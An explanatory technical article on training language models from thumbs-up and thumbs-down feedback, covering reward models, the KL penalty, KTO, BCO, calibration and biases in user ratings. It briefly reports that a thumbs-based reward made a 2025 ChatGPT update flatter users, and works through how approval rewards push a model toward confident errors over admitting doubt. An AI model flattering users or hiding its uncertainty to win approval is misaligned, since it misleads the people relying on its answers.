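# How binary human feedback on model outputs shapes language model behaviour

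## What is binary feedback, and who gives it?

Binary feedback is a good-or-bad judgement of a single answer from a language model. Most people know it as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under replies from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models. Developers collect these judgements to monitor their products, and some also train models on them, so one person's rating can change what a model later writes for other people.

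Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the second-highest mountain in Africa, which is Mount Kenya. The chatbot replies, in two well-written sentences, that the answer is Mount Meru in Tanzania, not far from Kilimanjaro. The user, who doesn't know the right answer, is glad to have a reply and presses thumbs-up.

The thumbs-up records only that the user approved of the answer. It doesn't record that the answer was wrong, or that it sounded certain because it came without a "probably" or an "I think". The user might still have pressed thumbs-up if the chatbot had called Mount Meru a guess, and might have pressed thumbs-down on the correct answer, Mount Kenya, if the chatbot had added a remark about owning an atlas.

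An approval signal is a bit that records whether a person liked or accepted an answer. A correctness reward is a bit that depends on checking the answer against a known solution or a test. The Mount Meru answer is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt, and it gets a 1 for approval and a 0 for correctness. Either bit can go into the same training program, and the bit alone doesn't show which kind it is.

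Data from a working product show the gap between approval and truth. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations with signs that the chatbot had led the user to believe something false. It was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's guidance and regretted it. A likely reason is that people notice when they regret an action but not when they hold a false belief. However, the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more truthful reply.

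### From a judgement to a changed model

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response ends. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\pi(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

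Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are its tokens. The model is a probability distribution over all the responses it could give. If it were asked the mountain question a hundred times, Mount Meru might come up in 55 replies, Mount Kenya in 40 and something else in the rest. Training on feedback changes these shares.

Pretraining produces the initial distribution. A developer adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data to change how it behaves. The data may be example answers written by people, or people's judgements of the model's own answers.

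Training on judgements takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from trial and reward. The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The reward is a number attached to a response, say 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. A rater is anyone whose judgement is used in training. Raters can judge only a small part of a model's output, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements, and use its score as the reward.

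Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) set out this chain formally in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a person's input as a measurement, which the developer translates into something that can update the reward model. The policy then learns to maximise the estimated reward $\hat{r}$, because no one has access to the true reward $r$. They add that a true reward may not exist where quality is a matter of taste, which seems right for a letter of condolence. The mountain question does have a true answer, but a reward model trained on thumbs does not estimate whether a response contains it.

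### What other forms of feedback add

Developers have other ways of asking for a judgement.

| Form | What a rater might do with the Mount Meru answer | What a developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | Press thumbs-up | The rater accepted this answer, for an unknown reason |
| Pairwise comparison | Prefer it to a second answer | Which of the two the rater likes better |
| Score | Give it 4 out of 5 | A degree of approval, on that rater's own scale |
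| Written comment | Write "No, it's Mount Kenya" | What the rater thinks is wrong, in a form that is harder to turn into a number |

Training usually uses pairwise comparisons. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert warns that the "chosen" answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. A rater choosing between two wrong answers, such as Mount Meru and Mount Elgon, will probably pick the better-written reply. If the rater could give each reply a separate thumbs up or thumbs down, they could reject both. Developers also do not always keep the extra detail in a comparison. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a binary signal to train the reward model.

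Rating replies on a scale can give little more information than a thumbs up or down. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid online workers to question language models about unfamiliar topics and rate the replies from 1 to 5. Workers rarely changed their rating within a session, so the researchers added a question that made them compare a reply with the previous one. A statistical model using basic features of the text and the workers' mouse and eye movements explained only about 5% of the variation in the ratings. The eye-tracking also showed that some workers barely read the replies.

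Of the forms of feedback in the table, only a comment could let a rater tell a developer about Mount Kenya. But comments take the rater the most work, and they may be wrong.

### Annotators, users and automatic checkers

According to Lambert, the human feedback data for the most popular models comes from paid professional annotators, who are hired through contracts with specialist vendors and follow long written instructions. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks. Annotators can look things up if their instructions and pay allow it. For one small evaluation, Chang and colleagues told their annotators to search the internet because errors in a small model's answers were hard to spot at first glance. Without that step, an annotator's verdict on a factual answer mostly records whether someone unfamiliar with the question approved of the answer.

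Ordinary users rate replies for free, and they know better than any annotator what they wanted. But they are often poor judges of factual answers, because they asked about something they didn't know.

An automatic checker is a program that assigns the binary label. It may compare the last line of a solution with the known result, or run code against tests. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good, so a correctness reward covers only what the program checks. Checkers also need questions with checkable answers, which rules out much of what people ask chatbots.

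The kind of binary feedback depends on whether anyone compared the answer with something other than their own impression of it, not on who gave the feedback. An annotator with an answer key supplies a correctness reward, and so does a user who runs the chatbot's code and presses thumbs-down only if it fails a test.

### From Tetris to dialogue systems

People were training programs with praise and blame before modern chatbots existed. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval of its moves. The program learned to predict these signals, as a reward model does now, and chose the move it predicted would get the most approval.

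James MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, published in 2017, around the fact that human trainers' signals depend on what the learner already does. Trainers praise a beginner for a move but stop once it is routine. COACH therefore takes a positive signal to mean that the move was better than the learner's usual behaviour, not that the move has a fixed value. A thumbs-up may well depend on a model's usual behaviour too. Users who have grown used to good answers may stop rewarding them, and their ratings would then understate how much the model had improved.

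Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) brought votes to open-ended conversation in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. They put a varied set of small dialogue models online, with buttons to upvote or downvote each response, and kept 45,179 pairs of user message and reply. They then trained new bots on this stored data alone, each to maximise one kind of reward. A penalty kept the bots close to a pretrained language model. Without it, a bot rewarded for asking questions did nothing but ask questions, at the maximum length allowed.

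Jaques and colleagues encouraged users to vote but concluded that votes were still too sparse to train on well, and that signals in the users' own text, such as their mood, worked better. Their figures support a weaker claim, because new users' ratings placed the bot trained on votes third of eight. Its total rating was 14.5, in a range from 12.1 to 15.5, and the margin of error on most totals was about two points either way. These results concern only approval, since the conversations were small talk, in which correctness hardly mattered.

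### The buttons in today's products

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback. The request usually included a binary vote, most commonly thumbs up or thumbs down, and often a follow-up form with preset reasons or a text box. Nearly all of the 32 invited complaints, while fewer invited praise or asked for details of it.

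It is less clear how users interpret the thumbs. Frik and colleagues, who worked with the online marketplace eBay, watched 13 of its users try a prototype. Participants readily used the thumbs to report unhelpful or irrelevant answers, but in scenarios that seemed more serious, such as a harmful reply, some looked for another way to report the problem. They also disagreed about whether they were rating the text on the screen or the feature as a whole. The sample was small and limited to eBay users, but if even a few people in a hundred rate the feature, a developer who attaches their votes to single answers is training on mislabelled data. Offering more rating options did not obviously help, as one participant said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray".

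Frik and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say they use user feedback to help improve and monitor their systems. That description could cover many uses. Lambert notes that some applications use such data to train future models, while others use it only to compare existing ones. OpenAI has been more specific once, when it later said that a reward based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes was one reason a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

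Few responses get a rating. An often-cited figure is that 1–3% of users give explicit feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes it from an earlier source, and Chang and colleagues cite *DRIFT* for it, so the two papers amount to one piece of evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured the rate in nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations with it, comprising some 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of the conversations. These were professionals using an internal tool at work, and the rate for a public chatbot could differ. Even if only 2% of conversations were rated, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would collect ratings on two million of them.

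The larger difficulty is who the raters are. Wang and colleagues say that people who rate tend to hold extreme opinions. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed system in which 34% of the ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of answers were satisfactory. They take both numbers from an earlier filing of their own. If all votes are sincere, dissatisfied users must vote about nine and a half times as often as satisfied ones to produce this gap.

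Morandi and Viswanathan also simulated the problem on public data, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for true quality. The plain average of the votes differed from those scores by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied outside information about how often people press each button. Even a perfect correction would recover only the share of answers that users find satisfactory, including the Mount Meru answer.

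Because votes are scarce, researchers also look for implicit feedback in what users type next. Nam and colleagues found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, over 13 times the rate of thumbs votes. But implicit feedback is hard to identify consistently. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), annotators marked 227 instances of feedback in 74 conversations, while an earlier team had marked 107 in almost the same set. Like a thumbs vote, tone reflects whether the user approves of an answer, and Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be pleased with one that is plausible but subtly wrong.

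### Calibration: how sure the answer sounded

A thumbs up or down doesn't record how confident an answer sounded. To study a model's confidence, researchers compare it with how often the model is right. Confidence can mean either a number the model states in its answer ("I am 90% sure") or the probability it assigns to the answer internally, and the two can differ. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence should be correct.

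Take 100 answers, each given at 90% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap is 30 percentage points, in the direction of overconfidence. Expected calibration error extends this to answers with different levels of confidence. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

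Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If we add another 100 answers to the example, all given at 60% confidence, and 58 of them are right, the second group's gap is 2 points. The expected calibration error is then the average of 30 and 2, or 16 points.

A model can have a low calibration error without being accurate. If it gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its error is zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The formula also ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it treats underconfidence and overconfidence the same.

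Developers have to measure accuracy here by checking the answers, not by counting approvals. Suppose users had given a thumbs-up to 90 of the 100 answers in the first group. A developer who counted each thumbs-up as a right answer would find a gap of zero, even though the model was wrong 40 times.

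## How does training use a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down?

Developers train on votes in two main ways. They can train a reward model to predict the votes and then train the language model to get high scores from it, or they can skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rated responses.

### Predicting the vote

A reward model for votes is a classifier. It takes a prompt and a response and gives a probability $p$ that the response would get a thumbs-up. Training adjusts the classifier to minimise the binary cross-entropy, where $s$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down:

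$$\ell = -s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p)$$

This loss is near zero when $p$ is close to the actual vote and grows without limit as $p$ approaches the opposite vote. Suppose 60 of 100 users press thumbs-up on the same answer. A classifier that predicts 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98, while a prediction of 0.6 gives 0.67, the lowest possible. Training therefore moves the prediction towards the share of raters who approve, which turns many binary votes into a graded score.

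Developers also have to decide how to treat the many responses that get no vote. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta on heart reactions and counted every response without a heart as a 0. Only about 0.1% of responses had a heart, so they oversampled these to 10% of the training data. Such oversampling inflates the scores. For example, a response that one user in 500 would react to gets a score of about 0.18 instead of 0.002. The order of the responses stays the same, but the gaps between their scores change, which matters when the policy trains on the scores.

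Counting silence as disapproval can mislabel responses that users liked, according to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies signals such as copying a response, which people do often with factual answers and rarely in casual conversation, however satisfied they are. Its method, ImplicitRM, estimates both the probability that a user likes a response and the probability that the user would act on it. Suppose users like a certain response 60% of the time. If only 10% of them would copy a response they liked, seeing no copy should lower the estimated probability that the user liked it from 60% to 57%, but if 90% would copy it, the estimate should fall to 13%.

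The researchers simulated silent users on three datasets with known ratings. A classifier that counted silence as a 0 explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels, while ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%. They generated the silence with the same two-step model that ImplicitRM assumes, so the gain with real users could be smaller. The labels in these tests rated the overall quality or safety of each response, and a better estimate of which users were satisfied does not measure whether the responses they received were true.

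### The penalty for drifting from the reference model

A policy that maximises the reward and nothing else can end up with very odd behaviour, like the bot that Jaques and colleagues rewarded for asking questions. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy is trained to maximise

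$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is a number the developer chooses. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

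It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

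The formula multiplies each response's old probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

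In an invented example, a model can respond to a hard question with the correct answer, a confident wrong answer, or "I am not sure". Users can't check the answer. They approve of the correct answer 70% of the time, the wrong one 60% of the time, and "I am not sure" 20% of the time. The reward model has learned these rates exactly.

| | Correct answer | Confident wrong answer | "I am not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
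| Probability before training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Reward (thumbs-up rate) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| exp(reward/0.1) | 1,097 | 403 | 7.4 |
| Old probability × exp(reward/0.1) | 548 | 121 | 1.5 |
| Probability after training, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.817 | 0.180 | 0.002 |
| Probability after training, $\beta$ = 1 | 0.560 | 0.304 | 0.136 |

At $\beta$ = 0.1, training on approval makes this model more accurate. Errors fall from 30% of responses to 18%, but "I am not sure" also falls, from 20% to 0.2%. Among responses that don't give the correct answer, the share that express doubt drops from 40% to about 1%, so after training almost every failure is a confident error.

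Training multiplies the ratio of any two responses' probabilities by $\exp((r_1-r_2)/\beta)$. The 0.1 gap in approval between the correct and the wrong answer therefore multiplies their ratio by 2.7, while the 0.4 gap between the wrong answer and the admission of doubt multiplies theirs by 55.

The penalty also explains why the optimal policy still sometimes gives the wrong answer. A policy that always gave the correct answer would get the highest reward, 0.700, but the penalty would reduce its total to 0.631. The optimal policy gets a reward of 0.681, but its penalty is smaller, so its total is higher, at 0.651.

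With a stronger penalty, errors can increase. At $\beta$ = 1 they rise slightly, from 30% to 30.4%, because users approve of the wrong answer more often than of the model's average response, which starts at 57% approval. Weakening the penalty then reduces errors, since the correct answer raises the average and the wrong answer falls below it. This reduction depends on users liking correct answers a little better. If they approved of both answers 70% of the time, errors would rise to 37% at $\beta$ = 0.1, because the wrong answer would gain part of the share lost by the admission of doubt.

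Real training only approximates the formula because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, calculating the optimum exactly would require a list of every possible response. Developers instead use reinforcement learning algorithms, which draw responses from the policy, score them and adjust the model a little at a time. The reward model will also score some responses wrongly, and the exponential magnifies these errors along with real differences in approval.

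### Training on the labels directly

Reinforcement learning is slow and often unstable, partly because the policy has to keep writing new responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by using the formula for the optimum in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

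Any policy can therefore serve as a reward model. If it makes a response more likely than the reference model does, it gives that response a high implied reward. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses to give the one a rater preferred a higher implied reward than the other.

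A single thumbs-up has no second response to compare with. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, *KTO*, 2024), uses a reference point instead. The idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, each further gain matters less to them, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

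KTO takes the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model and compares it with a reference point $z_0$:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),\qquad z_0=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Each labelled response then has a value:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

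Here $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ control how much desirable and undesirable examples count. The loss is the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$ over the dataset, where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for that example's class. Minimising it makes thumbs-up responses more likely relative to the reference point and thumbs-down responses less likely. The label applies to the whole response, so a thumbs-down affects the correct words in a bad answer as well as the wrong ones.

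The reference point, $z_0$, is the policy's average drift from the reference model. Measuring it properly would require drawing new responses, the slow step that KTO was meant to avoid. Instead, the program takes a small batch of examples, pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt, and checks how much more likely the policy has made these mismatched responses. It uses the average as its estimate of $z_0$, or zero if the average is negative. If training has only made a cheerful tone more likely everywhere, $z_0$ rises along with the implied rewards and the loss barely improves, so the policy has to learn something more specific about the responses that people liked.

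KTO draws less on Kahneman and Tversky's psychology than its name suggests, so its performance is the better argument for the method. Kahneman and Tversky's typical subject weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO's default weights are both 1, so it has no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge monetary gambles.

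### How KTO performed

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They trained on public datasets of pairwise comparisons. For KTO, they split each pair and labelled the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. They then used GPT-4 to judge whether the trained model's response to a test prompt was better than the response that ordinary fine-tuning would have used as its target.

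Although KTO was trained without information about which responses had been paired, it did about as well as DPO at every model size when both methods followed supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Without that stage, KTO beat DPO on the three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

The labels recorded approval, but they came from converted pairs of answers, not from anyone pressing a thumbs button. When both answers in a pair were good, the slightly worse one was still labelled "undesirable", which a user seeing it alone might have found odd. The researchers call this conversion naive. They also kept just one response per prompt in a dataset called OpenAssistant, which removed 72% of the data and left no pairs. The KTO model trained on the remaining data won 63% of its comparisons, against 60% for DPO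 on the full data. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the result is evidence that KTO can work without pairs, but hardly that it works better without them.

A 7-billion-parameter model solved 39% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Training it with DPO raised the score to 40%, and training it with KTO instead raised it to 53.5%. The labels came from AI ratings of responses to general prompts, not from checked solutions. The same KTO run raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 57.2% to 58.6%. Approval labels can evidently help a model answer some kinds of question correctly, but here they did little on a test that relies heavily on factual knowledge.

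### When one kind of vote is rare

Users rarely give equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. To test training on unequal numbers, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples and kept all the undesirable ones, leaving one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones. To compensate, they set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and $\lambda_U$ to 1. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the remaining data still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

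From experiments of this kind they derived a rule of thumb for $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples:

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}$$

The desirable class as a whole should count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the undesirable class, which is the reverse of loss aversion. The researchers suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones, and that tasks such as preventing toxic language may need the opposite weighting. The same could be true wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

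The weights also determine what happens to a response on which raters disagree. If a share $p$ of them approve, its average value is

$$\lambda_U(1-p)+\big[\lambda_D\,p-\lambda_U(1-p)\big]\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta-z_0)\big)$$

The sign of the bracket determines whether KTO's loss favours making the response more or less likely. With equal weights, the sign changes at 50% approval. In the hard-question example, the correct answer has 70% approval and the confident wrong answer has 60%, so both are above the threshold, while "I am not sure" is far below it. Raising the probability of one answer leaves less for the other, so the wrong answer may not become more likely, but its labels do push its probability up.

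Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for cases where raters disagree about which of two responses is better. With equal weights, the best policy under KTO gives only the response that the majority prefers, whereas DPO can favour the minority's choice if the reference model leaned strongly towards it. They consider this an advantage of KTO, and it probably is for noisy judgements of style. But if six out of ten raters prefer Mount Meru to Mount Kenya, a fully optimised KTO policy will answer Mount Meru every time.

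Weights compensate only for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In the deployed system that Morandi and Viswanathan cite, 34% of ratings were positive, so the rule of thumb would make a thumbs-up count between 1.9 and 2.9 times as much as a thumbs-down. Weights can't replace the votes of satisfied users who gave no rating, and those users may have liked different kinds of answers from the users who voted.

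### Why KTO neglects extreme examples

The slope of the logistic curve controls how strongly each example changes the model. For a single response, the size of KTO's update is proportional to

$$\beta\,\lambda_y\,\sigma(u)\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big),\qquad u=\beta(r_\theta-z_0)$$

The product $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ is largest, at 0.25, when $u$ is zero, and shrinks towards zero as $u$ moves away in either direction. Suppose $\beta$ = 0.1, the reference point is zero, and a thumbs-up response has a log-ratio of −50 nats (units of natural logarithm). Then $u$ is −5 and the product is 0.0066, about 38 times smaller than its maximum. Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, modest differences per token can add up to −50. A 200-token response reaches that value if the policy makes each token, on average, 22% less likely than the reference model did.

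At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and all examples within a class count equally. A thumbs-up response's log-ratio reaches −50 only after other examples have pushed the policy strongly away from that response. The user may have pressed the wrong button, in which case the small update protects the model from a bad label. Or the response may be good in a way that the rest of the data does not teach, such as a correct answer to a question that most responses get wrong.

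KTO's loss can't separate these cases because it depends only on the label and the two probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the danger, which they call underfitting, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. At $\beta$ = 0.01, an example at −50 nats would get an update only 6% smaller than one at zero, but a mislabelled example would then have nearly full influence too.

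### Binary Classifier Optimization

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead returns to the binary cross-entropy that trains a reward model, but applies it to the policy's implied reward, $r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The policy in effect becomes the classifier. A thumbs-up response adds $-\log\sigma(r_\theta)$ to the loss, and a thumbs-down response adds $-\log\sigma(-r_\theta)$.

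With cross-entropy, an example keeps its influence even when the policy gets it badly wrong. The table compares the two methods for a thumbs-up response at $\beta$ = 0.1, with both reference points at zero and each method's update scaled to 1 at the centre.

| Log-ratio (nats) | KTO | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| −20 | 0.42 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +20 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| +50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

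The model therefore keeps learning from both hard and mislabelled examples. The right method for a set of votes depends on how many of the surprising votes are mistakes, which developers rarely know.

Jung and colleagues also explain why labels on single responses can do the work of comparisons. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt, DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. They prove that the cross-entropy is always larger:

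$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\;<\;-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

The proof takes one line of algebra. Since $-\log\sigma(a)=\log(1+e^{-a})$, the right-hand side is the logarithm of a product:

$$(1+e^{-r_w})(1+e^{r_l})=1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}+e^{-r_w}+e^{r_l}$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the first two terms alone, and the remaining two are always positive. Reducing the cross-entropy therefore lowers an upper bound on the pairwise loss. If a classifier scores every good response above zero and every bad one below it, it also ranks each good response above each bad one.

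The cross-entropy is an upper bound on DPO's loss, but it can be far too high. If the preferred response has an implied reward of 12 and the rejected one has 10, the order is right and DPO's loss is only 0.13, but the cross-entropy is 10 because the rejected response's reward is above zero. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) moves the dividing line from zero to $\delta$, the midpoint between the average implied rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. Here $\delta$ would be 11 and the cross-entropy would drop to 0.63.

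Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's dividing line is in the wrong place because KTO's estimate of it can't go below zero. As a policy moves away from the reference model, the average log-ratio on the reference model's responses must become negative, and a line stuck at zero hinders this.

### When the two kinds of vote come from different prompts

The inequality compares two responses to the same prompt, but real votes do not come in such pairs. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, most of its thumbs-up responses will be to requests for writing and most of its thumbs-down responses will be to requests for code. A classifier trained on these data can reduce its loss considerably by telling prose from code, without learning much about what makes either good.

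The 2024 version of BCO deals with this by giving each thumbs-down example a weight equal to the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{thumbs-up})}{p(x\mid \text{thumbs-down})}$$

in which $x$ is the prompt. Suppose writing accounts for 80% of the thumbs-up prompts and 20% of the thumbs-down prompts, and coding for the rest. A thumbs-down on writing then gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a thumbs-down on code gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. After weighting, the thumbs-down data are also 80% writing, so the classifier can no longer use the topic to predict the label. To estimate the ratio for real prompts, Jung and colleagues trained a small separate classifier to guess the vote from the prompt alone.

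They tested this on AI-rated responses, counting only the top score as a thumbs-up. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, their 1.6-billion-parameter model won 12.2% of comparisons when trained with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the dividing line moved, 14.8% with reweighting alone, and 16.2% with both changes. The improvement is consistent but modest, and the labels again recorded approval, here by an AI judge.

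The drawback in the coding example is that a complaint about code now counts a quarter as much as before, although code is where this chatbot most needs to improve. Jung and colleagues also tried leaving the thumbs-down examples unchanged and applying the inverse weights to the thumbs-up ones, which would give the rare praise for good code more influence. This gave the best result in comparisons with one Llama model's responses, but did worse than no reweighting in comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The evidence therefore supports correcting for the mix of prompts, but doesn't settle whether to reweight the thumbs-up or the thumbs-down examples.

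In tests published in 2025, Jung and colleagues found that BCO matched DPO on two datasets of pairs, while KTO generally did worse than DPO. On a third dataset, they counted a helpfulness score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, and BCO beat DPO on all four models they tried. These results conflict with those in the KTO paper, and in each case the researchers' own method won. Part of the reason may be that Jung and colleagues used the same settings for every method, apart from the number of passes through the data. KTO usually works best with a learning rate (the size of each training step) two to ten times DPO's. But KTO also did well at DPO's usual rate in its original tests, so this can't be the whole explanation.

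### Changes since 2024

No single method has replaced KTO and BCO. Work on binary labels has instead focused on fixing particular weaknesses of the 2024 methods. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still described the standard procedure as supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model on comparisons, then reinforcement learning.

One weakness of KTO is that it learns from a fixed collection of responses, often written by another model, while reinforcement learning scores fresh ones. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) measured the difference on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Versions of KTO, DPO and a reinforcement learning algorithm that trained on fresh responses won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often against a strong opponent as versions that trained on stored ones. A reward model supplied all the labels, so this test too measured approval.

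The researchers closed the gap on stored data by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and keeping each token's probability ratio between 0.22 and 4.48. The first change accounted for most of the improvement. Because the reference model now follows the policy, the drift penalty limits how fast the policy moves but no longer ties it to its starting point.

Liu and colleagues warn that their method doesn't work with all stored data. Results were clearly worse with the quarter of responses that were least likely under the original model. Votes on a chatbot's own recent responses would probably be suitable, since the chatbot wrote those responses.

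Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, point out that averaging all the implied rewards in a batch together makes BCO's dividing line drift toward the more common label. With 10 thumbs-up responses at +2 and 90 thumbs-down responses at −2, the joint average is −1.6, while the midpoint between the two groups is 0. They instead keep a separate running average for each class and use the point halfway between them. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) offers one loss for comparisons, binary labels and scores, and tests it on extremely imbalanced binary data.

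To train a model to imitate one person's writing, Ma and colleagues treated that person's texts as thumbs-up examples and everyone else's as thumbs-down examples. Much of what other people write is good, so a plain binary loss would teach the model to avoid good writing along with other people's habits. They therefore estimate how much the two groups of texts have in common and subtract that part from the loss on the negative examples. An ordinary thumbs-down causes a similar problem when a user rejects a mostly correct answer for one bad sentence, although what that answer shares with good ones is harder to estimate.

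*ToolRec* (2026) adapts KTO to suggested queries on a device, where the label is whether the user clicked. Each example has two weights, one for how clearly the user's behaviour shows a preference and one for how useful the suggestion is to the system. Training uses the larger weight if the user clicked and the smaller if they didn't, so an ignored suggestion counts heavily against the model only if both weights are high.

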